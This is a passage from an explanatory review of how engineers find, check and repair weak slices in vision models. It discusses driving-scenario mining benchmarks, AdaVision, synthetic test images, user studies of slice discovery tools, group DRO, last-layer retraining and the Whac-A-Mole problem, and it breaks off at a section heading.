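Triggers can miss the worst failures. If a car passes close to a pedestrian whom its sensors didn't detect and its driver didn't notice, nobody brakes, so the car saves no clip. If the car also saves some clips at random, the developer may find such cases and can estimate how often they occur.

### Mining driving logs for scenarios

Many dangerous situations involve movement, so no single image shows them. Scenario mining searches recorded drives for a described event, such as a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) built a benchmark for this task from 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. Each recording lasts 15 to 20 seconds. A system has to decide whether the described event occurs in a recording and, if so, mark which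 objects take part and when.

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100. It combines how well a system finds the right objects with how well it follows each one over time, counting only the moments when the description applies. Unless the table shows otherwise, the methods start from the same automatically generated records of where each object moved, called tracks.

| Method | HOTA-Temporal |
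|---|---|
| Keep every object of the class named in the description | 19.2 |
| Compare CLIP embeddings of each object with the description | 17.2 |
| Give the tracks and the description to GPT-5 | 37.2 |
| RefProg: have a language model write a search program | 50.1 |
| RefProg with tracks made by human annotators | 64.8 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 53.4 |

Embedding search did worse than a search that used only the type of object in the description. Davidson and colleagues explain that an image cropped to one car doesn't show the other road users or what happened before and after.

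In RefProg, the team's own method, the language model writes programs using a library of functions such as "turning", "near" and "in the same lane". For "vehicle being crossed by a jaywalking pedestrian", the program looks for vehicles with a pedestrian crossing in front of them away from a crosswalk. Programs fail when the library lacks a suitable function, as it did for weather and lighting.

RefProg also has an advantage on this benchmark. The team created many of the descriptions by having a language model combine functions from the same kind of library, so there is often, by design, a program that finds the right answer. On nuPrompt, a dataset made by others, RefProg still beat the previous best method, but by only 0.265 to 0.259 when both used the same type of perception model.

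Scores in the 2026 competition were much lower, probably because the organisers had increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and, for every description, added recordings in which the event doesn't occur. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists the winner at 38.5 and RefProg at 26.3. The winner's lead over RefProg grew from 3 points to 12.

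The third-placed system, AutoMine, scored 36.4. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* how its score on the validation recordings rose as they added each part.

| Version | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Program written by a language model | 22.1 |
| + repaired tracks | 24.0 |
| + better functions | 31.5 |
| + correction after trial runs | 34.0 |
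| + reworded descriptions | 35.0 |

The better functions measure movement over several frames instead of one, and use a vision-language model to check things missing from the tracks, such as traffic lights and road surfaces. In trials, AutoMine runs each program on real recordings and returns the results to the language model, which can then fix mistakes such as a limit so strict that nothing passes. Cao and colleagues added the parts one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

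More automation does not guarantee a better result. Deng and colleagues had a coding agent write the programs and a second session review them, then used a vision-language model to discard events it could not detect in the video. Their method scored 27.9, less than two points above RefProg. They do not report each stage's effect, so it is unclear which stages helped. The last stage could also discard real events that are hard to see.

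AutoMine was the best system in 2026 at picking out the right moments, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching moments a system finds and the share of other moments it rejects. If both shares are 77% and an event occurs in 1,000 of 1,000,000 moments, the system would flag 770 matching moments and about 230,000 others, so about 1 in 300 flagged moments would be a match.

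The benchmark contains only about four hours of driving, while the events that matter most for safety may occur once in thousands of hours. In an earlier version of the paper, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also judged RefProg too slow for real-world use. Another competition, NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, tests recall more directly by requiring systems to find every matching clip among more than 600 videos.

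### Searching with a person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets a person steer an embedding search towards a model's failures. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion web images. AdaVision then runs the model on these pictures, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

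The next query is a point between the topic's embedding and a mix of the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferably failures. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with the topic at (1, 0) and a failure at (0.6, 0.8), the query halfway between them, scaled to length 1, would be (0.89, 0.45).

| Image | Similarity to the topic | Similarity to the new query |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
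| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The topic alone cannot separate the two images, but the new query favours the one that resembles the failure. AdaVision also trains a small classifier on the user's marks and uses it to show likely failures first. When the user finishes a topic, the language model GPT-3 suggests more topics based on those that produced the most failures.

Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector, and 8 tested a model that writes captions. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched only by topic and suggested nothing. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with the full tool,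 compared with one who did so with the simpler version.

Some findings matter for safety. For example, users discovered that Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. Others found that the classifier reported a microwave in pictures of kitchen worktops where there was none.

The team also compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes. For each topic that described a real subject, they retrieved new images and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic.

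| Source of topics | Failure rate of a large classifier | Failure rate of an older classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a" plus the class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision used a person's time and billions of images, while Domino used only ImageNet's small validation set. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a larger search with human help than for any particular algorithm. Users had also developed their topics on LAION-5B, the same collection the team then used for the test. But the larger classifier still failed on 23% of the images the team collected from Google for the same topics, so the weaknesses were not limited to LAION-5B.

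The study counted the failures people found but did not measure what share of the model's weaknesses those failures covered. A search that moves towards known failures will find more of the same kind. Gao and colleagues also warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP performs worse as descriptions get more complicated.

### Making the missing images

If no archive contains the case, an engineer can make pictures of it. In 2021, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues released 3DB, a tool that does this with computer graphics. The user supplies 3D models of objects and chooses what to vary, such as the background, the camera angle and the light. An engineer could render a lorry at 36 angles, under 5 levels of light and against 10 backgrounds, to make 1,800 images. Because the program places the lorry in each image, its position is already known and nobody has to label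 anything. But the user has to choose in advance what to vary, and somebody has to build the 3D models.

LANCE (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs instead. One model writes a caption, a language model changes a detail in it, such as "in the sun" to "in the snow", and an image generator alters the photograph to match. The engineer can then compare a detector's results on each photograph and its edited version. Suppose the detector finds 190 of 200 stop signs in the originals and 150 after the edit, with 45 found only in the originals and 5 only in the edited versions. If the edit had no effect, those 50 changes should split about evenly, so a split of 45 to 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

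Wiles and colleagues (2022) used image generation to look for unknown weaknesses. Their method clusters a classifier's errors, writes a caption for each cluster and generates more images from the caption to see whether the classifier fails again. Unlike Domino, it checks each description on new images. Gao and colleagues report that AdaVision's topics had failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. The comparison is only rough, because Gao and colleagues used real photographs and Wiles and colleagues used generated images.

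More recent systems generate video. In 2025, the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates footage from several car cameras at once and lets the user set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. In 2026, Waymo announced a world model, a system that generates how a scene unfolds in response to the car's actions. It produces both camera and laser-scanner data, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. With video, developers can test whether a detector keeps track of a pedestrian who disappears behind a van. Generated video also introduces new faults, because an object that changes shape between frames could confuse a tracker in ways that would never happen on a real street.

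### Is the failure real?

The main objection to generated images is that the model may fail because they are artificial. Gao and colleagues note that many methods of generating test images introduce artefacts. An edit that adds snow might blur the lettering on a stop sign or even remove the sign, in which case the detector would be right not to report one. An engineer therefore has to check that each image still matches its label.

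Edits that shouldn't affect detection can help measure the effect of editing artefacts. In the stop-sign example, the detector found 40 fewer signs after the editor added snow. If it also finds 30 fewer when the same editor only changes the colour of a parked car, most of the loss probably comes from the editing. If it finds only two fewer, snow is the more likely cause.

The best reply to the objection is to confirm the failure on real photographs. Engineers can use synthetic images to work out what to look for, then search for real examples with embeddings. The snow-covered stop signs that AdaVision's users found were real photographs. A severe weakness can be confirmed with a small collection. If a detector misses 12 of 30 real overturned lorries, the 95% interval for its error rate on them is about 25% to 58%, far above a usual rate of 5%.

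When no photographs of a rare case exist, the engineer may be able to stage it with props on a closed track. 3DB did this on a small scale by arranging real objects to match its rendered scenes, and the classifier's successes and failures mostly carried over to the real scenes. A failure that nobody can photograph or stage remains a hypothesis, though it may still justify a precaution such as a lower speed.

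Good results on synthetic images need the same caution. An image generator learns from existing pictures, so it may draw a clean, typical version of something that looks different on a real road. A detector that finds every generated lorry lying neatly on its side in daylight may still miss a real one at night with its load spread across both lanes.

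## Do these tools lead people to real weaknesses?

An engineer who runs a slice discovery method on a new model gets groups of images. The engineer must still work out and describe what the images in each group share, then decide what to do about it, such as sending cars to film more snowy roads. If the description is wrong, the new footage may not improve the model, and the real weakness remains. Researchers have mostly tested the algorithms and have studied this human step much less.

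### PlaneSpot and SpotCheck

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, presented both a slice discovery method, PlaneSpot, and a way of testing such methods, SpotCheck. PlaneSpot works on one class at a time:

1. Take the classifier's own embedding of every image in the class.
2. Compress each embedding to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a flat map.
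3. Add a third number, the classifier's confidence in the class multiplied by a weight.
4. Fit a mixture model to these three numbers, much as Domino does with its longer embeddings.
5. Rank the groups by their error rate times their number of errors.

A group of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8 (an error rate of 0.4 × 20 errors) and ranks above a group of 10 images with 8 errors, which scores 6.4 (0.8 × 8). The team chose a two-dimensional map because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions and a person can look at the map directly. On several public datasets, known weak slices separated on the map, but many formed small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

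SpotCheck generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a model to say whether a picture contains a square. The pictures vary in six to eight properties, such as the background colour and whether the square is above the centre line. SpotCheck plants weak slices by giving every training image in them the wrong label. Each slice combines five to seven of the properties. The models were right on about 99% of images outside the planted slices and on almost none inside them, so the planted slices gave a complete list of each model's weaknesses.

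With a complete list, the team could count false findings as well as discoveries. A returned group belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. The slice counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose a planted slice has 100 images, and a method returns one group of 50 images, 45 of them from the slice, and another group of 40, with 36 different images from the slice. Each group is 90% pure, so both belong to the slice. Together they contain 81 of its 100 images, so the slice counts as found.

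The team also planted weak slices, such as "zebras" and "elephants with people", in models trained on COCO photographs. For these, it lowered both limits to 50%.

| Method | Slices found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, which uses a decision tree | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

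All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier limits. They also found a smaller share of the slices when a model had two or three, often because they merged several into one group. Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, which plants one weakness per model, may therefore make the methods look better than they are. Slices that combined more properties were rarer, and every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding them. All four had more trouble finding slices that depended on the square's position.

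The choice of settings mattered too. Two settings of Spotlight did almost equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow slices. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 models with known weaknesses, which an engineer with a real model cannot do.

The low share of false groups is probably too optimistic because, as in the GESD benchmark, there were almost no ordinary errors for a method to group by accident.

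### Fifteen people and 180 descriptions

The same four researchers then tested the methods with people in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision or had worked in the field. The model listed the objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it.

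The study covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, the team used only photographs that contained it, so every error was a miss. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices per object, and a baseline supplied four random sets of misses. Three students looked at each of the 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced it. Each student saw the slice's top 20 images, with the misses framed in red, then wrote one description and marked the images that fitted it. This produced 180 descriptions.

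The team judged each description by its performance gap:

$$\text{Gap}(f,\Phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here *D* is the set of images that contain the object, Φ is the subset that matches the description, and each sum counts the images that the model *f* gets right. The gap is the model's accuracy on the whole class minus its accuracy on the described group. A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

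Finding every matching image would have taken too long, so the team estimated the gap from samples. CLIP ranked the images by similarity to the description, and a team member looked through up to 80 of them and kept the first 40 that matched. For comparison, the team used the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli" rather than the whole class, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures first. The model found the broccoli in 88% of those 100 images but in only 58% of all broccoli images.

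The team found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the descriptions, and 70 of those descriptions (51%) were correct. The table also gives results for two other checks. One compared the same samples with the whole class, and the other compared the whole class with images that were closer to the description than to the plain phrase.

| Source of slice | Correct, main check | Correct, whole class as comparison | Correct, different image search |
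|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Both tools beat the random misses in all three checks, but only Domino's lead was statistically significant in the main one. The significance test treated the descriptions as independent, although three students described each slice. Even if each slice counted only once, Domino's lead of 38 points would be about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. PlaneSpot had beaten Domino in the tests with planted weaknesses. Domino did better with people, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). A method that scores well on a benchmark may therefore not produce slices that people can easily interpret correctly.

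The percentages are much less certain than the ranking. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model was right on 47% of the matching images from the main search and 30% of those from a different search. That 17-point difference is nearly as large as the 20-point limit. Descriptions of real but smaller weaknesses also count as "incorrect", since a group that is 15 points worse than average fails the check.

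Some of the descriptions counted as correct may also be wrong, because the matching images came from the same test set that the tools had searched. Suppose a model finds 90% of all giraffes and 90% of giraffes near water, and a slice includes ten giraffes near water that the model missed. If all ten are among the 40 matching images and the model is right on 27 of the other 30, its accuracy on the sample is 67.5%. That is 22.5 points below its overall accuracy, so the description counts as correct even though the model is no worse at finding giraffes near water.

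The main check also left out 44 descriptions with too few matching images, though rare conditions often matter most in safety work.

### When 18 of 20 failures show snow

The tools' slices looked more convincing than random sets of misses. Students found them easier to describe and, on average, marked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with 9 for the random sets. But the number of fitting images hardly predicted whether a description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' slices.

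A slice of similar errors can lead an engineer to a weakness the model does not have. In a made-up example, a test set has 2,000 photographs of cars, 600 of them taken in snow. The model misses the car in 60 of the snowy photographs and 140 of the others, so it finds the car in 90% of each group. But the snowy misses look alike, so a slice discovery method puts many of them together and returns a slice of 20 misses, 18 of which show snow. An engineer who saw this slice would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the model does worse in snow.

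In this slice, 90% of the failures involve snow, but the engineer needs to know what share of snowy images fail, which is 10%. Slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors, so they tend to leave out similar images that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues see this as a result of how the methods work, so better clustering alone may not solve it. One student asked for a way to retrieve other images during the task to see how good a description was.

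### When people disagree about a slice

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. In one case, the students described the same 20 images in three different ways.

Even judging whether two descriptions meant the same thing was difficult. Two annotators compared 120 pairs, and at least one of them called 48 pairs equivalent, but they disagreed about 22 of those. The team counted all 48 as equivalent, so the measured agreement among the students would have been even lower if both annotators had been required to agree.

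The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, people often described a slice as two groups joined by "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group per slice. If a slice mixes two real weaknesses, as often happened in the SpotCheck tests, two students could name different ones and both be right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a debugging team could collect several descriptions of a slice and discuss them.

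### Explanations of single predictions

Some engineers look for the causes of errors with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Yan and colleagues consider the maps effective for single images but say they require expertise, can encourage confirmation bias and do not scale to large numbers of images. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) suggests in its title that explanations of this kind may also fail to reveal spurious correlations that engineers don't already know about.

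Unknown correlations are harder to find with these maps, as the chest-drain case shows. A radiologist who already suspects that the model relies on the drain can check whether the map highlights it, but someone without that suspicion sees a bright patch on one side of the chest and may take it for the collapsed lung. Even a clear map doesn't measure the performance gap. If the map for a missed stop sign highlights the snow around it, the engineer still has to count how many snowy signs the model misses.

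### What the studies of VISLIX and VibE measured

Two tools from 2025 let users test their own ideas as they explore a model's errors. VISLIX, by Yan and colleagues, clusters a detector's false positives and misses using an embedding of each object and its surroundings. Language models and vision-language models then write an explanation of each cluster. Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving, averaging nearly seven years' experience, tried it on detectors of cars, people, chairs and dogs. They had a ten-minute tutorial, explored for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, and then filled in a questionnaire.

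One specialist, who suspected that snow affected the car detector, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the cut-off until the slice contained 5 false positives and 8 misses. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 for the slice, while the detector's overall results work out at about 0.80 and 0.78. The slice's lower scores support the specialist's suspicion, but the sample is small, since the scores imply only three correct detections.

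The reason is that VISLIX builds such a slice by searching the written explanations, which exist only for errors, and then adding correct detections that lie very close to those errors in the embedding. A car that stands out clearly on a snowy road could lie too far from those errors to be included. The figures are therefore weak evidence about snow, for the same reason as in the example of 18 snowy failures. The specialist would have needed all the snowy cars, including those the detector found.

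The specialists liked VISLIX overall, though two called its explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. For one slice, VISLIX reported that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for dogs. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that towels and pillows partly hid the dogs or that the detector boxed only part of each dog.

Yuan and colleagues' tool, VibE, searches all the images, including those the model handled well. It also uses GPT-4 to suggest possible causes by comparing captions of the ten worst and ten best images in a cluster. Six engineers, two for each of three models, used VibE for 15 to 20 minutes and then gave an interview.

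In one session, an engineer examined a cluster of 109 COCO images on which a detector had placed boxes badly. In one of the worst images, she noticed that the labels were inconsistent, with some boxes around a single banana and others around a whole pile. GPT-4 suggested "fruit in market", and a search for that phrase returned 77 of the 109. The other 32 were not significantly worse than the dataset as a whole, so she concluded that the fruit images explained most of the cluster's low score, largely because of the inconsistent labels. (With only 32 images, a modest weakness could easily go unnoticed.)

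As in the student study, people reached different conclusions. Two engineers examined the same model, which generates new views of an object from one picture, and gave explanations for its errors that could both be right. One attributed the errors to objects with holes, such as plant pots, and the other to input pictures taken from an unhelpful angle.

All six engineers found VibE valuable. Together, the two studies are good evidence that specialists can learn the tools quickly and use them to form plausible theories. But neither study reports how many of the theories were confirmed on new images, or how many weaknesses the same people would have found without the tool. AdaVision's study did compare the full tool with a simpler version, and Johnson and colleagues checked every description for which they had enough images. Yuan and colleagues say a larger quantitative study is needed.

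### Treating a discovered slice as a hypothesis

About a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices failed the main check. At that rate, an engineer who describes 20 slices would get about five descriptions wrong and couldn't tell which ones from the slices alone. Each description is therefore a hypothesis to test before collecting data or changing the model.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, make the same division for text models. Suppose a developer notices that a toxic-comment filter has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. To find out whether this is a pattern, the developer has to test many more comments about Muslims, including ones that never use the word "Muslim". People tend to test what is easy to pick out. In 20 popular projects on a site for sharing model evaluations, Yang and colleagues found that developers had almost exclusively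 tested slices based on existing labels or simple code, such as text length.

For images, the test needs the same precautions as for any weak slice found by a search. The engineer should set the limit in advance and use fresh images picked by someone who doesn't know the model's answers. The description must also be precise enough for another person to sort images by it, such as "stop signs less than 30 pixels tall" rather than "stop signs far from the camera". The engineer should collect images of the whole class for comparison in the same way as the matching images, because a search that favours clear pictures could otherwise hide part of the gap.

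The test can be quick. Johnson and colleagues looked at 80 images for each description, which would take less than seven minutes at five seconds per image. Finding enough new images of a rare condition can take much longer, but the engineer would need those images to fix the model anyway.

When two people describe a slice differently, the engineer can test both descriptions at once. Suppose one person blames snow for a set of missed stop signs and another blames dusk. The engineer collects 200 new images for each combination and gets these invented results:

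| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| No snow | 4% missed | 20% missed |
| Snow | 5% missed | 21% missed |

Dusk raises the miss rate by 16 points, while snow barely changes it. The original slice may have pointed to snow only because many of the dusk photographs were taken in winter.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should retrieve images that contradict the user's theory. Most tools instead show more images like the ones that suggested the theory. An engineer who suspects that snow makes the model miss signs could start with the snowy signs it detected. If it detected hundreds and missed few, the theory is probably wrong.

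## Does repairing a weak slice improve the model overall?

Once an engineer confirms a weak slice on fresh images, some repair will usually improve the model on that slice. Overall improvement is less certain, because training on one group of images can change the model's predictions on all the others.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If a slice is weak because it is rare in the training data, the engineer can collect more images of it. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 training images show rainy nights. Adding 3,000 more, preferably from many different roads, raises their share from 3% to 5.8%. Classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input can also learn from sentences. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, who built DrML, continued training such classifiers on sentences describing the weak slices. They report large gains on the matching images and little effect on other images.

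If bad labels are the cause, the engineer has to correct them in the test set as well as the training set. Otherwise a better model can score lower because it disagrees with the incorrect test labels.

To remove a spurious correlation, the engineer needs images that break the pattern, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains and of chest drains without a collapsed lung. More images of the usual kind will not remove it, because if 80% of new collapsed-lung X-rays show a drain, the model can keep relying on the drain.

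Editing existing images is another way to break the pattern, if the edits are accurate. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset where most birds appear on a matching background. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, from 74.1% to 94.0%. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.0%. Across three datasets, 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

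Some slices have no good repair. A pedestrian who covers only a few dark pixels may be impossible to recognise, however many examples the model trains on. The developer can then restrict the system's use, for example by lowering a car's speed on rainy nights or sending certain X-rays straight to a radiologist. The system must detect when the restriction applies, because if it misses one rainy night in ten, the car will still drive at full speed on those nights.

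### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, so that group counts for about 1% of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss of any group:

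$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *g* for a group, *n_g* for the number of images in it, and *L* for the loss on image *xᵢ* with label *yᵢ*. The developer has to know which group each training image belongs to.

Training approaches this goal gradually by giving each group a weight *q*. After each step, the program updates the weights with

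$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where *L_g* is the group's average loss and η sets how fast the weights change. In this invented example, η is 0.5.

| Group | Average loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 25% | 18.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 25% | 37.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 25% | 26.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 18.4% |

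The next training step minimises the weighted sum of the four losses, so waterbirds on land now count twice as much as waterbirds on water. The weight of waterbirds on land keeps growing as long as that group has the highest loss.

The method can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training images. Every group's training loss then falls almost to zero, which leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by strongly penalising large parameters or stopping training early. The table gives test accuracies for Waterbirds and for recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits.

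| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Portraits, average | Portraits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Blond men, the smallest group in the portraits, make up about 85 of every 10,000 training images (0.9%). If they are the ordinary model's worst group, group DRO with a strong penalty gets at least 39 more of those 85 right, but it makes about 130 more errors in total. That could be worthwhile if errors on this slice are dangerous and the extra errors are harmless.

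### Last-layer retraining

A classifier's last layer multiplies each of the network's features by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the right features but give the wrong ones too much weight in this layer. Their repair has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
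2. Take labelled images that the network did not train on, with the same number from every group.
3. Run the network on them and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these features with logistic regression, a simple method that finds one weight per feature.

Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Ordinary training might give them weights of 1.0 and 1.5. A waterbird on land then scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model classifies it as a landbird. The background does not help predict the bird in the balanced images, so its new weight will be close to zero. With weights of 2.0 and 0, the same image scores +2.0, and the model classifies it correctly.

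In one test, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when plain grey replaced the scenery. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%, so both networks had learned to recognise the birds.

Last-layer retraining is quick and needs group labels for only a small set of images. In Alavi's re-runs, its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on the portraits, compared with 86.3% and 87.6% for group DRO. But it cannot supply a feature the network never learned. Alavi also trained a network from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Retraining only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on the same images gave 71.3%.

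### The bicycle experiment

Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested whether a slice found by GH-ESD, their description-based search method, could help repair an object detector. The slice was "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They used GH-ESD to mark which of the 3,252 COCO training images containing bicycles were likely to show this occlusion. They then compared ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) with a version of group DRO that used the marks.

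| Repair | Average precision, bicycles | Average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Slice-aware group DRO | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The slice information may not be the reason for the large gain, because the two repairs also differed in training method and learning rate. The slice-aware run used a learning rate five times as high, so each step changed the detector more. Ordinary fine-tuning might have improved the detector more than it did if it had used the same rate.

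The group weights started equal and hardly changed during training. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.00001, and ten passes through the images in batches of 16 make about 2,030 steps. Even if one group's loss were higher than another's by 1 at every step, its weight would end up only about 2% higher. Because the groups were combinations of object class and the image's mark, equal weights favoured rare objects of all kinds, not bicycles in particular.

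Two more runs would help separate the explanations, one with ordinary fine-tuning at the higher learning rate and one with group DRO and randomly shuffled slice marks. Zhang and colleagues also report scores only for bicycles, so the detector may have become worse at finding people or cars.

Their tests on classifiers compare slice discovery methods more directly. For GH-ESD, Domino and FACTS, they scored each image by its best match with any discovered slice, then retrained the last layer on the highest- and lowest-scoring images. For LADDER, they used its own repair method, which trains one classifier per slice and combines the classifiers. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

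| Source of slices | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% |

The differences on Waterbirds are small enough to be due to chance. On the portraits, Domino and FACTS both found the weak slice with a precision-at-10 of 0.90, but the same repair gave results 23 points apart. A discovery method's precision on its top ten images is therefore a poor guide to how useful its slices will be for repair.

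### The Whac-A-Mole problem

The main objection to repairing one slice at a time is that a model that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with UrbanCars, a set of artificial images that each show a car against a background with another object beside it. The model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

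In the training images, the background and the nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time. An urban car usually stands in an alley or on a crosswalk, next to something like a fire hydrant. Only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have both an unusual background and an unusual object. The test images contain every combination of car type, background and object equally often.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below the average when a cue is unusual. The table converts these drops to accuracies. The average is for the same mix of images as in training.

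| Training | Average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When given only background labels, group DRO raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by about 10 points but lowered it on unusual objects by about 17. An engineer who retested only the background slice would miss this drop. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as a cue that is right 95% of the time, so the model can still do well on its training groups by relying on the object.

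Each of the last three columns is based on about 125 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little, but a 17-point drop is too large to attribute to chance. Labels for both cues greatly improved results on the hardest images but lowered the average by six points.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often predicted "carton". They then retrained the last layer on images with altered textures to reduce the network's reliance on a different shortcut. Afterward, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. Across all classes, the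 accuracy lost to the watermark grew from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

Li and colleagues' solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut on images edited to change that cue. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights each layer's output accordingly. On UrbanCars, this method scored 94.6% on unusual backgrounds, 94.0% on unusual objects and 90.8% on both, with an average of 96.7%. The developer has to list the shortcuts beforehand, so the method doesn't protect against undiscovered ones.

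### When does one repair cause another failure?

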